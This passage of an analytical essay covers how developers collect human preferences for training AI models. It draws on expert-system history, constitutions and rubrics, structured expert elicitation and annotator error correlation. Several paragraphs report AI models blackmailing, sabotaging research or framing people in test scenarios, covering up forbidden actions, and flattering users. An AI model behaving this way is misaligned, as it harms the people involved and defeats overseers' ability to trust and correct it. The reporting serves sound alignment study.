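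The paper's experiments add little support. Reward models trained on real human preferences picked the preferred answer in only 40% to 44% of pairs, and mixing in scores from a language model raised this to between 44% and 47%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so these results suggest a fault in the training or scoring and cannot establish a limit on human feedback. The rise in accuracy from 70% to 100% on school mathematics problems is also weak evidence, because it came from giving more weight to an additional signal that indicated whether the answer was correct.

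### Does the model already know what people value?

The amount of information needed to train a general-purpose assistant depends mostly on what the model has learned before preference training. Some people think developers have to convey human values in detail, which would take an enormous number of labels. Others think a language model has already learned those values from text, and training only has to identify them.

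Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Value Is Fragile* (2009) and other essays that human values have to be specified in detail, because people care about many different things and no short formula generates them all. Leaving out just one can ruin the result. Yudkowsky's example is a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom, which might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. The Pong program is a small real case of the same problem, since its reward model had captured part of the goal and the program pursued that part without limit. The argument still applies to models that can describe human values well. A model that can predict what a kind person would do won't necessarily do it, and it has also learned about cruelty from the same text. Something still has to select the right behaviour, even in situations that nobody thought to include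 in the training.

The case for pointing is that a model trained to predict human writing must already have some representation of what people care about. Without one, it could not convincingly continue the apologies, quarrels, legal judgments and advice columns it was trained on. Developers then need only enough bits to pick out one way of behaving from those the model can already produce. If there were 1,024 equally likely ways of behaving, picking one would take 10 bits, or 28 comparisons.

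*LIMA* (2023), by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, was the best-known early evidence for this view. They trained a language model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without a reward model or preference labels. In 43% of cases, human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better. The team concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, the initial training on text, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use with users. But a full written answer conveys far more information than a preference label, so 1,000 examples are not equivalent to 1,000 labels. Judges who compare ordinary answers also learn little about how a model behaves under pressure.

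Newer models give the view more support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Given a choice between the values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human, each worked out more fully, evhub would find it close but would probably pick Claude's. In the same post, evhub expresses serious worry about future models.

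In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far training carries over to new situations. They used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted lowered the rate only to 15%. The team then regenerated the answers with instructions that led the assistant to explain its ethical reasons, and removed the instructions before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of the same kind lowered it to about 1%.

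Three million tokens (words or parts of words) from a quite different dataset had the same effect as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never faces the dilemma itself. The model trained on the advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the team left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude.

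These token counts overstate how much information people supplied. Claude wrote the scenarios and the advice, while people contributed the constitution, some instructions and the design of the process, which amount to much less than three million tokens. This input was enough only because Claude could already reason well about ethics when prompted. The experiment therefore favours the case for pointing on the question of what the model knows.

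It also shows how easily the pointing can fail. Most of Claude 4's earlier safety training used conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think that outside such conversations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about AIs that turn on people. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

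Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey makes this point after describing a year in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. These observations carry some weight against the more encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*, because Lindsey's company had been using that paper's methods since Claude Opus 4.5.

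Recent evidence also supports the other side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But each fault already had a public benchmark, so people had specified what was wrong before the agents started.

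This disagreement affects how many comparisons developers should plan for. If 10 bits are enough to select a way of behaving and the model then keeps to it everywhere, 28 well-chosen comparisons would be enough. If the selection holds only within one kind of situation and there are 500 kinds, the requirement is 5,000 bits, or about 14,000 comparisons. Both totals are minimums and the 500 is invented, but the difference between them comes entirely from how well the training generalises. Given the knowledge in a pretrained model, developers are unlikely to have to convey human values from scratch. The number of situations in which they have to select those values again is much less certain, and it probably differs between a model that answers questions and one that runs software for days.

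A pilot can narrow this estimate for a particular project. The developer sets aside two groups of test prompts, one similar to the training prompts and one from whole categories left out of training, such as medical questions or tasks that use tools. The developer then trains the model on a quarter, half, and all of the pilot labels, measuring the error on both groups each time. If both errors fall together, the model is applying what it learns from the labels broadly, and the developer can extend the curve to estimate how many more labels to buy. If the error falls only on the prompts similar to the training prompts, more labels of the same kind will not help with the left-out categories, and the developer has to budget for each of those separately.

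## Asking for rules or for judgments of cases

An editor at a publisher with a house style could write down the style's 20 choices in a few minutes, and a correct list would convey all 20 bits. Conveying the style by comparing poems would take at least 56 comparisons, or nearly an hour at the pace He and colleagues measured.

But people are often wrong about their own practice. If the editor has a 10% chance of misdescribing each choice, a list of 20 choices has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of being entirely right. Asking the editor again won't help much, because the second list will probably contain the same mistakes. The model repeats a mistake in a rule in every poem the rule covers, whereas a slip in one comparison is usually noise that the other answers outweigh.

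So the choice between rules and cases depends on how well people can state what they do. In the 1970s and 1980s, people building expert systems found that experts had difficulty explaining how they worked, and they called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

### How a knowledge engineer worked

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. It stored medical knowledge as rules, each with conditions and a conclusion. One rule concluded that bacteria are probably *Bacteroides* if they are rod-shaped, are gram-negative (a staining test result), grow without oxygen, come from the blood and probably entered through the gut. The person entering the rule also had to rate how likely the conclusion was on a scale of 1 to 10, in this case 9.

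A knowledge engineer, who knew the program but not the medicine, elicited these rules from the doctors. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) describe the routine in *Knowledge Engineering*. The expert told the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer made the changes and reran old cases to see whether they had broken anything. If they had, the two discussed the problem and began again. Otherwise the expert tried new cases, and if one went wrong, they also began again. They stopped when a substantial number of new cases caused no problems.

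The hardest part came before this loop, when the expert and the engineer had to agree on the concepts. An expert talking to a novice uses a simplified vocabulary that is probably too crude for solving real problems.

*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes how a Stanford group and a lung specialist in San Francisco built PUFF, a program that interprets breathing tests. They worked through 100 cases chosen to cover the range of diseases and produced 55 rules, or about one rule for every two cases. Gaps in the rules, and the wrong diagnoses they caused, sometimes surprised the specialist and sometimes frustrated them. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the team defined a match.

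The specialist spent less than 50 hours on this, a rate of at least 1.1 rules an hour. An annotator makes about 60 comparisons an hour, but each comparison concerns only two outputs, while a PUFF rule applies to every patient who meets its conditions. The group also saved time by reusing MYCIN's reasoning program without its rules about infections.

### Why experts could not just write the rules down

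No medical textbook of the time contained PUFF's rules, and the engineers got them by asking about cases. Feigenbaum writes that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and that painstaking work on a large number of specific problems brings out the knowledge he is unaware of.

Hoffman (1984), in *Methodological preliminaries to the development of an expert system*, describes an expert who looked at an aerial photograph and said that people sent to the area were likely to catch certain bacterial infections. Given the climate, the pattern of ponds and vegetation suggested that the bacteria were there. Hoffman explains that experts can use perceptual knowledge like this without being aware of it, so they may learn about their own knowledge while being interviewed. An interviewer who had asked for rules about reading photographs probably would not have heard one about bacteria.

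Hoffman tried four ways of eliciting such knowledge. Experts did their standard analysis, answered questions in a structured interview, interpreted photographs without the usual maps and background information, and worked on especially difficult photographs. The methods produced different amounts and kinds of information. In 1987 Hoffman proposed comparing methods by how many informative statements they yield per minute, including time spent on preparation and analysis. Unstructured interviews, the obvious way to begin, did poorly by this measure.

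A planner collecting preferences has the same options. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) sorts the techniques into analysis of the tasks experts usually do, interviews, and contrived tasks that reveal experts' reasoning without their having to describe it. For the publisher, these would be a study of manuscripts the editor has already marked up, a conversation about house style, and pairwise comparisons. Most preference datasets rely on contrived tasks, although the publisher may already have the marked-up manuscripts. The review *First generation expert systems* (1988) concludes that no technique is best in every situation, and that builders of expert systems tended to overvalue textbooks and experts' own accounts of how they solve problems.

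Rules also turned out to depend on each other. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that some experts needed to see similar rules when writing a new one, although the MYCIN team had assumed they would not. This was largely because the experts found it hard to choose the certainty number. They could tell that a piece of evidence was stronger than one they had already entered and weaker than another, so they placed the new rule between the two. People who could not give a reliable rating could still make comparisons, even between rules.

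The team had also assumed that experts could ignore how the program combined its rules, but experts sometimes could not write a sensible rule without knowing how it would affect the final answer.

### What rules cost to write and to keep

XCON, first called R1, is the best-known case of a rule base that people had to keep updating as a business changed. It checked orders for Digital Equipment Corporation computers, added missing parts and worked out how to fit together the roughly 90 components of a typical machine. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that XCON grew from about 700 rules to about 3,500 and took over 50 person-years to develop. That is roughly one new rule per person per week, though the same people also did other work on the system.

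Nearly half of the added rules refined what XCON already did. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and about 15% extended its job, for example to laying out cables. So about half the growth came from changes in what Digital sold or wanted, which no interview at the start could have captured.

In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, Feigenbaum recalls that maintaining XCON cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars because Digital's products kept changing. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had about 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That works out to about $870 per changed rule. Digital had good reason to pay, since by 1986 XCON was configuring over 97% of orders for its VAX-11 machines, faster and more accurately than before.

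Project Halo shows the cost of encoding knowledge that was already written down. Paul Allen's company Vulcan hired three teams to turn 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into formal rules. After four months, the resulting programs were tested on 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exams that American students take for college credit. Most of the correctness scores were above 40%, close to an average student's result. The estimated cost was about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for each team.

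One of the teams began by encoding the textbook without looking at any of the sample questions Vulcan had supplied. The resulting program could handle about 30% of them, and the team then revised it against those questions until it could handle about 70%. The second figure overstates the program's ability because the team tested it on the same questions it had used to revise it, but the first shows how much the rules missed when they were written without cases. All three programs also failed when asked to explain the difference between the small 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it, because they contained the facts but had no method for comparing them.

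With its next system, AURA, Vulcan tried to do without the knowledge engineer. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes how specialists in physics, chemistry and biology entered the knowledge themselves and other people then asked the questions. This removes an expensive intermediary, but specialists still can't enter reasoning that they can't explain.

### Rules people told against rules a program learned

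If experts judge well but explain badly, it may be better to collect their judgments and let a program find the rules. In 1980 Michalski and Chilausky tested this by producing two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. They described each plant by 35 features, such as the condition of its leaves and the time of year. For the first set, they interviewed plant pathologists and wrote down how the experts said they made a diagnosis. For the second, they gave a learning program 290 diagnosed plants, chosen to differ from one another.

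They tried both sets on 340 other plants. The learned rules ranked the correct disease first in 97.6% of cases, and the interview rules did so in 71.8%. However, the interview rules included the correct disease among their candidates in 96.9% of cases. The pathologists had mostly named the right signs but misjudged how much each should count. MYCIN's doctors had also found this weighting difficult.

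The experiment is weaker evidence against asking experts for rules than the scores suggest. Experts had helped to choose the features the learning program used, which was probably the most valuable information they could have given it. The test plants also came from the same collection as the training plants, so the experiment did not test which rules would work better on a new disease. The program needed only 290 examples because it had only 35 features to consider.

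META-DENDRAL had similar success in chemistry. It learned how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies substances by their fragments. Feigenbaum reports that it recreated rules the group had previously obtained from experts. It also found rules for a family of molecules that chemists had not fully worked out, and the experts judged these excellent. But its examples came from an instrument, so they did not contain human mistakes, as preference labels do. Even so, a program that averages out an annotator's inconsistency may outperform the annotator.

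### Correcting one case at a time

Compton and Jansen, who had maintained a program that interpreted thyroid tests, proposed a compromise in 1990. They argued that experts asked for a rule justify their conclusion rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification depends on which alternative they have in mind. Their method, ripple-down rules, therefore asks an expert only to justify one conclusion against another.

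Suppose the publisher's editor rejects a poem about a hamster's funeral and explains that an animal dies in it. The program stores the rule "if an animal dies, reject" together with the poem. Later it rejects a poem in which a goldfish eats a fly, and the editor disagrees. The program shows the editor both poems and prompts the editor for a feature that the new one has and the old one lacks. The editor answers that the dead animal is food. The program attaches this to the first rule as an exception and checks it only when that rule applies. The exception doesn't affect poems in which no animal dies, so the editor doesn't have to reread the other rules or work out a general policy on death.

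If the editor had picked a worse feature, such as that the dead animal is an insect, the program would have accepted a poem about a ladybird's funeral, and the editor would have had to correct it again. The editor may also have to enter the same lesson under several rules. But each correction is quick and responds to a real case that the program got wrong.

An annotator who ticks a reason after choosing between two answers does something similar. The contrast between the answers limits the reasons that make sense, so picking one is easier than describing what a good answer looks like. Ordinary preference training, though, adjusts the whole reward model rather than storing the reason as an exception, so a correction about flies can change the scores of poems about hamsters.

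### Other reasons expert systems declined

When pioneers of expert systems met at the Computer History Museum in 2018, the difficulty of getting rules from experts was only one of the reasons they gave for the systems' failure. Feigenbaum recalled asking the head of Fujitsu's laboratories what message to take back to the United States from Japan's experience. The reply was, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." The other pioneers blamed weak managers, tools that customers found too complicated, a lack of standards and IT departments that refused to run unfamiliar software, among other things. They also argued over whether there had ever been much of a market.

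The success of individual programs also counts against a single explanation. In a preliminary evaluation of MYCIN, a majority of expert judges rated its decisions as good as their own in 90% of cases. *Cognitive emulation in expert system design* notes that doctors still didn't adopt it in daily practice. XCON was useful for years, yet Digital nearly cancelled it three times. Bobrow and colleagues attributed this to the word "expert", which led people to expect the program to make no mistakes from its first day.

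Part of the technology survived as "business rules", which banks and governments use to enforce their own procedures. According to Paul Harmon, an analyst who followed the industry, this knowledge was easy to capture because it was already in a rulebook. Similarly, in preference collection, rules work well for things an organisation has decided, such as which topics are off limits or whose instructions take priority, but less well for judgments people make without knowing how, such as whether a poem is funny.

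### Constitutions and rubrics

AI developers have gone back to writing rules, in documents called constitutions or model specifications that describe how a model should behave. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a short list of principles. A language model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle. It then compared pairs of answers, using one of 16 principles picked at random each time, and the team trained on the results. The 16 principles contain less text than many annotators write in a day, and the model used them to produce a very large number of labels.

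This is possible because a language model can read an instruction such as "be warm without flattering anyone". MYCIN could accept only rules built from terms it already had, and the Halo teams spent two weeks translating the exam questions into formal languages. A modern developer can skip the translation, and the model also supplies common knowledge that the Halo programs lacked, including what a small 3 in a formula means.

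Rubrics, which are narrower, list criteria for scoring an answer, often with points attached. For *HealthBench* (2025), OpenAI had 262 doctors write criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each conversation has its own list, with 48,562 different criteria in total, or about ten per conversation. A criterion can add or subtract up to ten points. OpenAI uses a language model to check which criteria an answer meets, and found that the results matched a doctor's judgments about as well as another doctor's would.

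The doctors only had to say what matters when a particular person asks a particular question, which is much easier for an expert than stating general rules of medicine. But the criteria for one conversation may be useless for the next, so somebody has to write new ones for every training prompt.

Developers have avoided this by having models write the rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a model write rubrics from reference answers, then trained another model to satisfy those rubrics. The trained model did better on HealthBench than one trained on a single overall score from an AI judge. HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so the comparison favours training on rubrics.

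Lv and colleagues used people's judgments to check the rubrics themselves. They trained a model to write criteria for each research question and rewarded it when the report that scored best on those criteria was the one human experts preferred. As in the soybean method, the experts judge cases and the program finds the rules, but here the rules are in ordinary language that an auditor can read and dispute. The approach is promising, although the report that scores best on the written criteria is still often not the one most of the experts chose.

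The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study did better with simple comparisons than with detailed criteria, which is some evidence against having people score by rubric. A rubric can leave out something a lawyer would notice, or give it too few points.

### What a language model does not fix

Assigning points to criteria brings back the problem of choosing weights. A rubric for a user with chest pain might give ten points for advice to call an ambulance and two points for each of six facts about heart disease. An answer with all six facts and no mention of an ambulance would then score 12, beating an answer that only advises calling an ambulance, which would score 10. Each criterion is reasonable alone, so a doctor who saw only the list might approve it. The fault shows up only when someone scores those two answers.

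Principles in a constitution can also conflict. *Constitutional AI* picks one principle at random for each comparison, so it never has to settle a conflict. Some labels favor helpfulness and others favor caution, and the balance depends on how many principles mention each. Later documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec set explicit priorities, so that a developer's instructions generally override a user's. This settles the conflicts the writers thought of, but a document with 100 instructions contains 4,950 pairs, and the writers are unlikely to have considered them all.

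MYCIN's successors had software that looked for conflicts between rules. Buchanan and Shortliffe describe how it flagged rules with the same conditions but opposing conclusions, and rules made redundant by a more general one. These checks are exact only for formal rules. A language model can look for conflicts between principles written in ordinary sentences, but it may miss some, and two principles often conflict only in particular situations.

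Rules and labels can also conflict. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users, even though OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A planner who uses both rules and judgments has to decide which takes priority when they conflict, and then test whether the trained model follows that priority.

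Unforeseen cases are in one way harder to notice than they used to be. When no rule applied, a program like MYCIN couldn't reach a conclusion, so the gap was visible. A language model fills the gap from its prior. If the publisher's rules forbid dead pets but don't mention grandparents, that prior will determine whether a grandmother may die in a poem, and the poems will read just as smoothly either way. The model's guess will often be good, so people are less likely to check it.

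Models have made written rules easier to maintain. A developer who changes a principle can have a model relabel the old comparisons overnight, whereas one with 100,000 human comparisons and no written rules may have to pay people to judge again. Changing a principle still requires testing the new wording on the cases the old rules handled correctly, and training the model further before the change takes effect.

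### Combining the two

The publisher could start with the editor's list and use comparisons to correct it. If each of the 20 stated choices has a 90% chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, the list leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each choice, or 9.4 bits in total. Resolving that uncertainty takes at least 26 comparisons at 0.36 bits each, instead of 56 without the list. But if the developer treats the list as certain, no number of comparisons will reveal the two choices the editor probably got wrong.

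The comparisons should concentrate on cases where a rule is likely to fail, such as pairs where two rules conflict, pairs where the written rules favour one answer but the editor instinctively prefers the other, and subjects the rules don't cover. The MYCIN engineers kept an indexed library of old cases. After changing the rules, they ran these cases in batches overnight and recorded every case where the program's advice changed. A developer can do the same with a constitution or rubric, and have the people who wrote it review the changes in the results.

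Somebody also has to work out why each failure happened. The group that maintained XCON sorted reports into errors in the parts database, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in the order, and confusion by the person complaining. A named person was responsible for each kind of real problem. A preference project can similarly sort its failures into wrong rules, missing rules, good rules that the model misapplied, and cases that the annotator misread. Collecting more comparisons is reasonable when a rule is missing and nobody can put it into words, but it wastes effort when the editor could fix the problem by quickly rewriting a sentence.

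## Choosing the people and weighting their answers

The publisher's editor has one person's blind spots. If the publisher hires ten people to compare poems instead, it has to decide whom to hire and whether to give their answers equal weight. Risk analysts have faced both decisions since at least 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented how it had questioned experts about reactor safety and found that they disagreed widely.

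The methods that followed are called structured expert elicitation. Analysts use them when data are scarce but the quantity is measurable in principle, such as a new substance's toxicity to humans. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, note that experts are not needed to estimate the speed of light, because physicists can measure it, and cannot help with questions about a god's behaviour, because no science has relevant measurements.

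### The IDEA protocol, step by step

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains it for doctors planning trials in rare diseases, which have too few patients to provide much data.

A study has four roles. The problem owner chooses the questions and recruits the experts, the coordinator oversees the project, the facilitator runs the sessions, and the analyst processes the answers. Two people can fill all four roles. Preparation takes two weeks to four months. In that time the team recruits 10 to 20 experts, sends them the existing evidence, has two independent specialists check the questions for ambiguity, and rehearses the session. Collecting the answers takes another two to six weeks.

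In the investigate step, each expert works alone. For every question, such as how many of 20 patients would recover on the usual treatment, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the truth lies in the range. Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst rescales all the ranges to one level, often 80%. If an expert gives a range of 6 to 14, a best estimate of 10, and 60% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 0.8/0.6, which gives a range of 4.7 to 15.3.

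The experts then see everyone's ranges on one chart, without names, and discuss why they differ. The facilitator keeps any one person from dominating the discussion. Jiang and colleagues found 15 minutes enough to discuss two quantities. Afterwards each expert answers again in private, and only these second answers count. The analyst combines them, most simply by averaging the low, best and high values across experts.

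Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on events at the Great Barrier Reef whose outcomes were not yet known. They invited 305 people, of whom 76 answered the first round and 58 the second. The study took five weeks by email, with one conference call. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would see in a two-minute tow, and the true figure turned out to be 0.14. One participant first answered 60, realised during the discussion that this was a mistake, and changed it to 0.6.

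Of the 44 people who changed any best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. No control group answered twice without a discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time.

Delphi, an older method, also has experts answer, read each other's reasons and revise, but it runs over several rounds and aims for consensus. IDEA does not seek consensus. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* used IDEA with 33 participants and kept scores anonymous in both rounds so that group pressure would not distort them. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, brings experts together face to face to combine their judgments through discussion, which is expensive when they live far apart. SHELF also leaves an auditor with one agreed answer,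 whereas IDEA keeps each person's final answer.

### Reputation is a poor guide

Planners usually look for people with experience, qualifications and the respect of their colleagues. On the reef questions, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted how accurately people answered in their own subject. Colleagues had not recommended the most accurate participants. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six other expert panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched experience and publication records but not performance.

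These results come from people who already knew enough to take part, so they do not show that just anyone can judge legal work or medical advice. IDEA requires that experts understand the questions. Among those who do, a planner learns more from a test on sample tasks than from a longer CV.

### Cooke's classical model

Jiang and colleagues weighted every expert's answers equally. The classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988, gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which are questions from the experts' field whose answers the experts don't know but the organisers know or will soon learn. Forthcoming official statistics are a good source of these. Trivia questions are unsuitable because specialists answer them no better than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they judge matters in their field.

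For each question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The truth should fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile about one time in ten. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated chances were right would do at least this badly by chance. With ten seed questions, three misses give a score of 0.07, four give 0.01 and five give 0.002.

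Those figures count only misses. The full calculation compares the share of true values in each of the four intervals with the expected 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, so it also penalises experts whose estimates are always too high or whose ranges are far too wide.

The information score rewards definite answers. For one question it is

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the expert gives to each interval (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and rᵢ is the share of the whole scale that the interval covers. Suppose a teacher estimates what share of a class will ask to hear a poem again, and gives 20%, 40% and 60%. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the intervals cover 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the score is 0.56. A teacher who answers 35%, 40% and 45% scores 1.76. This score, unlike mutual information, ignores whether the expert is right, so the model multiplies it by the calibration score.

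Suppose the publisher asks three teachers about ten poems that a school has already tried, and then about a new one. To keep the arithmetic short, calibration here depends only on the number of misses, and each teacher's information score is based on one typical answer.

| Teacher | Misses in ten | Calibration | Typical answer | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.65 | 20%, 40%, 60% | 0.56 | 0.36 | 82% |
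| Ben | 3 | 0.07 | 30%, 40%, 50% | 1.15 | 0.08 | 18% |
| Cleo | 5 | 0.002 | 35%, 40%, 45% | 1.76 | under 0.01 | 0 |

The model drops experts whose calibration is below a cutoff, so Cleo gets no weight. The cutoff is the one that makes the combined answer score best on the seed questions, and it is assumed here to fall between Ben's calibration and Cleo's. If Ann gives a 30% chance that more than half the class will ask for the new poem again, Ben 60% and Cleo 95%, the combined estimate is 62% with equal weights and 35% with performance weights (0.82 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.6).

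Real panels can be this lopsided. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 seed questions, and their calibration scores ran from 0.45 to less than a hundred-millionth. Only two received any weight. Established specialists are often much too sure of their ranges. Across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of about 320 experts had calibration scores above 0.05.

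### Do the weights help on new questions?

Weights chosen to fit the seed questions will look good on those same questions. Analysts can rarely check the weights against the target questions, because nobody has measured the answers. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split.

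Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001. Performance weights typically scored 3.4 times as high as equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times as high on held-out questions.

Earlier tests were less favourable to performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but a year later they found no significant difference across 40.

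Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, and together they give tails a 50% chance. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the combined chance of tails falls to 32% when the toss to be predicted is a tail. Removing a head causes the same error in the other direction.

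The objection is sound, but how much the weights help remains uncertain. With ten seed questions, using 80% to set the weights leaves only two for each test, and Colson and Cooke judge success by the same product of calibration and information that the method uses to set the weights. On held-out questions, performance weights did somewhat worse than equal weights on calibration but scored higher on the product because their ranges were about twice as informative.

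A preference label is more like a best estimate than a range, so the result for medians matters more for annotation. In Eggstaff and colleagues' analysis of 62 studies, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of held-out predictions. The 75 million predictions overlap heavily, so they are much weaker evidence than their number suggests, but they still favor weighting by performance.

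The weights helped most in studies where at least one expert was well calibrated. If no one on a panel is well calibrated, the planner needs to recruit different people.

### Why the tenth person adds so little

Adding people helps only as far as they make different mistakes. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

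σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the errors were independent, m people would give a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent people the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| People | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 |

When people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten people count as 2.7 independent people, and no number of people counts as more than 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low". Five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 provide more information than any number of people at 0.3, so it can be better to recruit from a second country or profession before recruiting more people from the first.

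In the reef study, likewise, the average of all 58 participants' answers was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine. Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people per group, mainly because some will drop out.

A large group can also look more reliable than it is, because averaging makes its answers steadier without removing the bias its members share. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) separates each evaluator's random noise from their bias. If similar training gives twelve evaluators biases with a correlation of 0.9, averaging their answers cuts the noise to 0.29 of one person's but reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 independent people would.

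Measurements of this kind are now common for AI labellers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they carried as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been wrong. Weighting the better models more heavily recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models judging preference pairs had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

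Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8. But Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so mistakes that most people make were not counted as errors, which makes the annotators look better than they were.

To estimate ρ for a team of annotators, an auditor needs the correlation between their errors rather than their answers, since two excellent annotators agree because both are right. Measuring it requires items with known answers. It also requires annotators who have worked under normal conditions, because people who share a tiring schedule may start to make the same mistakes.

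### What carries over to annotation

Screening carries over most easily, provided the test is long enough. Suppose a developer wants to accept annotators who are right 84% of the time and exclude those who are right 70% of the time. With ten test questions and a pass mark of eight, 21% of the good annotators fail and 38% of the weak ones pass. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 39, these rates fall to 9% and 14%.

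A developer who knows annotators' accuracies can also weight their votes. If their errors are independent and one answer in each pair really is better, the best weight for an annotator with accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)). That is 1.66 for an annotator who is right 84% of the time and 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time, so two of the weaker annotators should narrowly outvote the stronger one, but not if those two tend to make the same mistakes.

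The training used in expert elicitation also applies to annotation. Jiang and colleagues give experts a practice question, such as tomorrow's temperature at noon, before the real ones, and let them see what their answers imply. Hemming and colleagues had the agencies that collected the reef data review every question in advance, yet two of the 14 questions were still ambiguous. An annotation team should expect some ambiguity in its guidelines too, and have a few people try them out before hiring the rest.

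In annotation, seed questions are called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a contract that pays annotators a base wage plus a bonus if they do well enough on golden questions hidden among the ordinary ones. A longer test measures effort more precisely, but once annotators can be confident of passing, they can relax until they are only just good enough. Adding questions therefore reduces the uncertainty about who gets the bonus much more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few dozen and a hundred golden questions.

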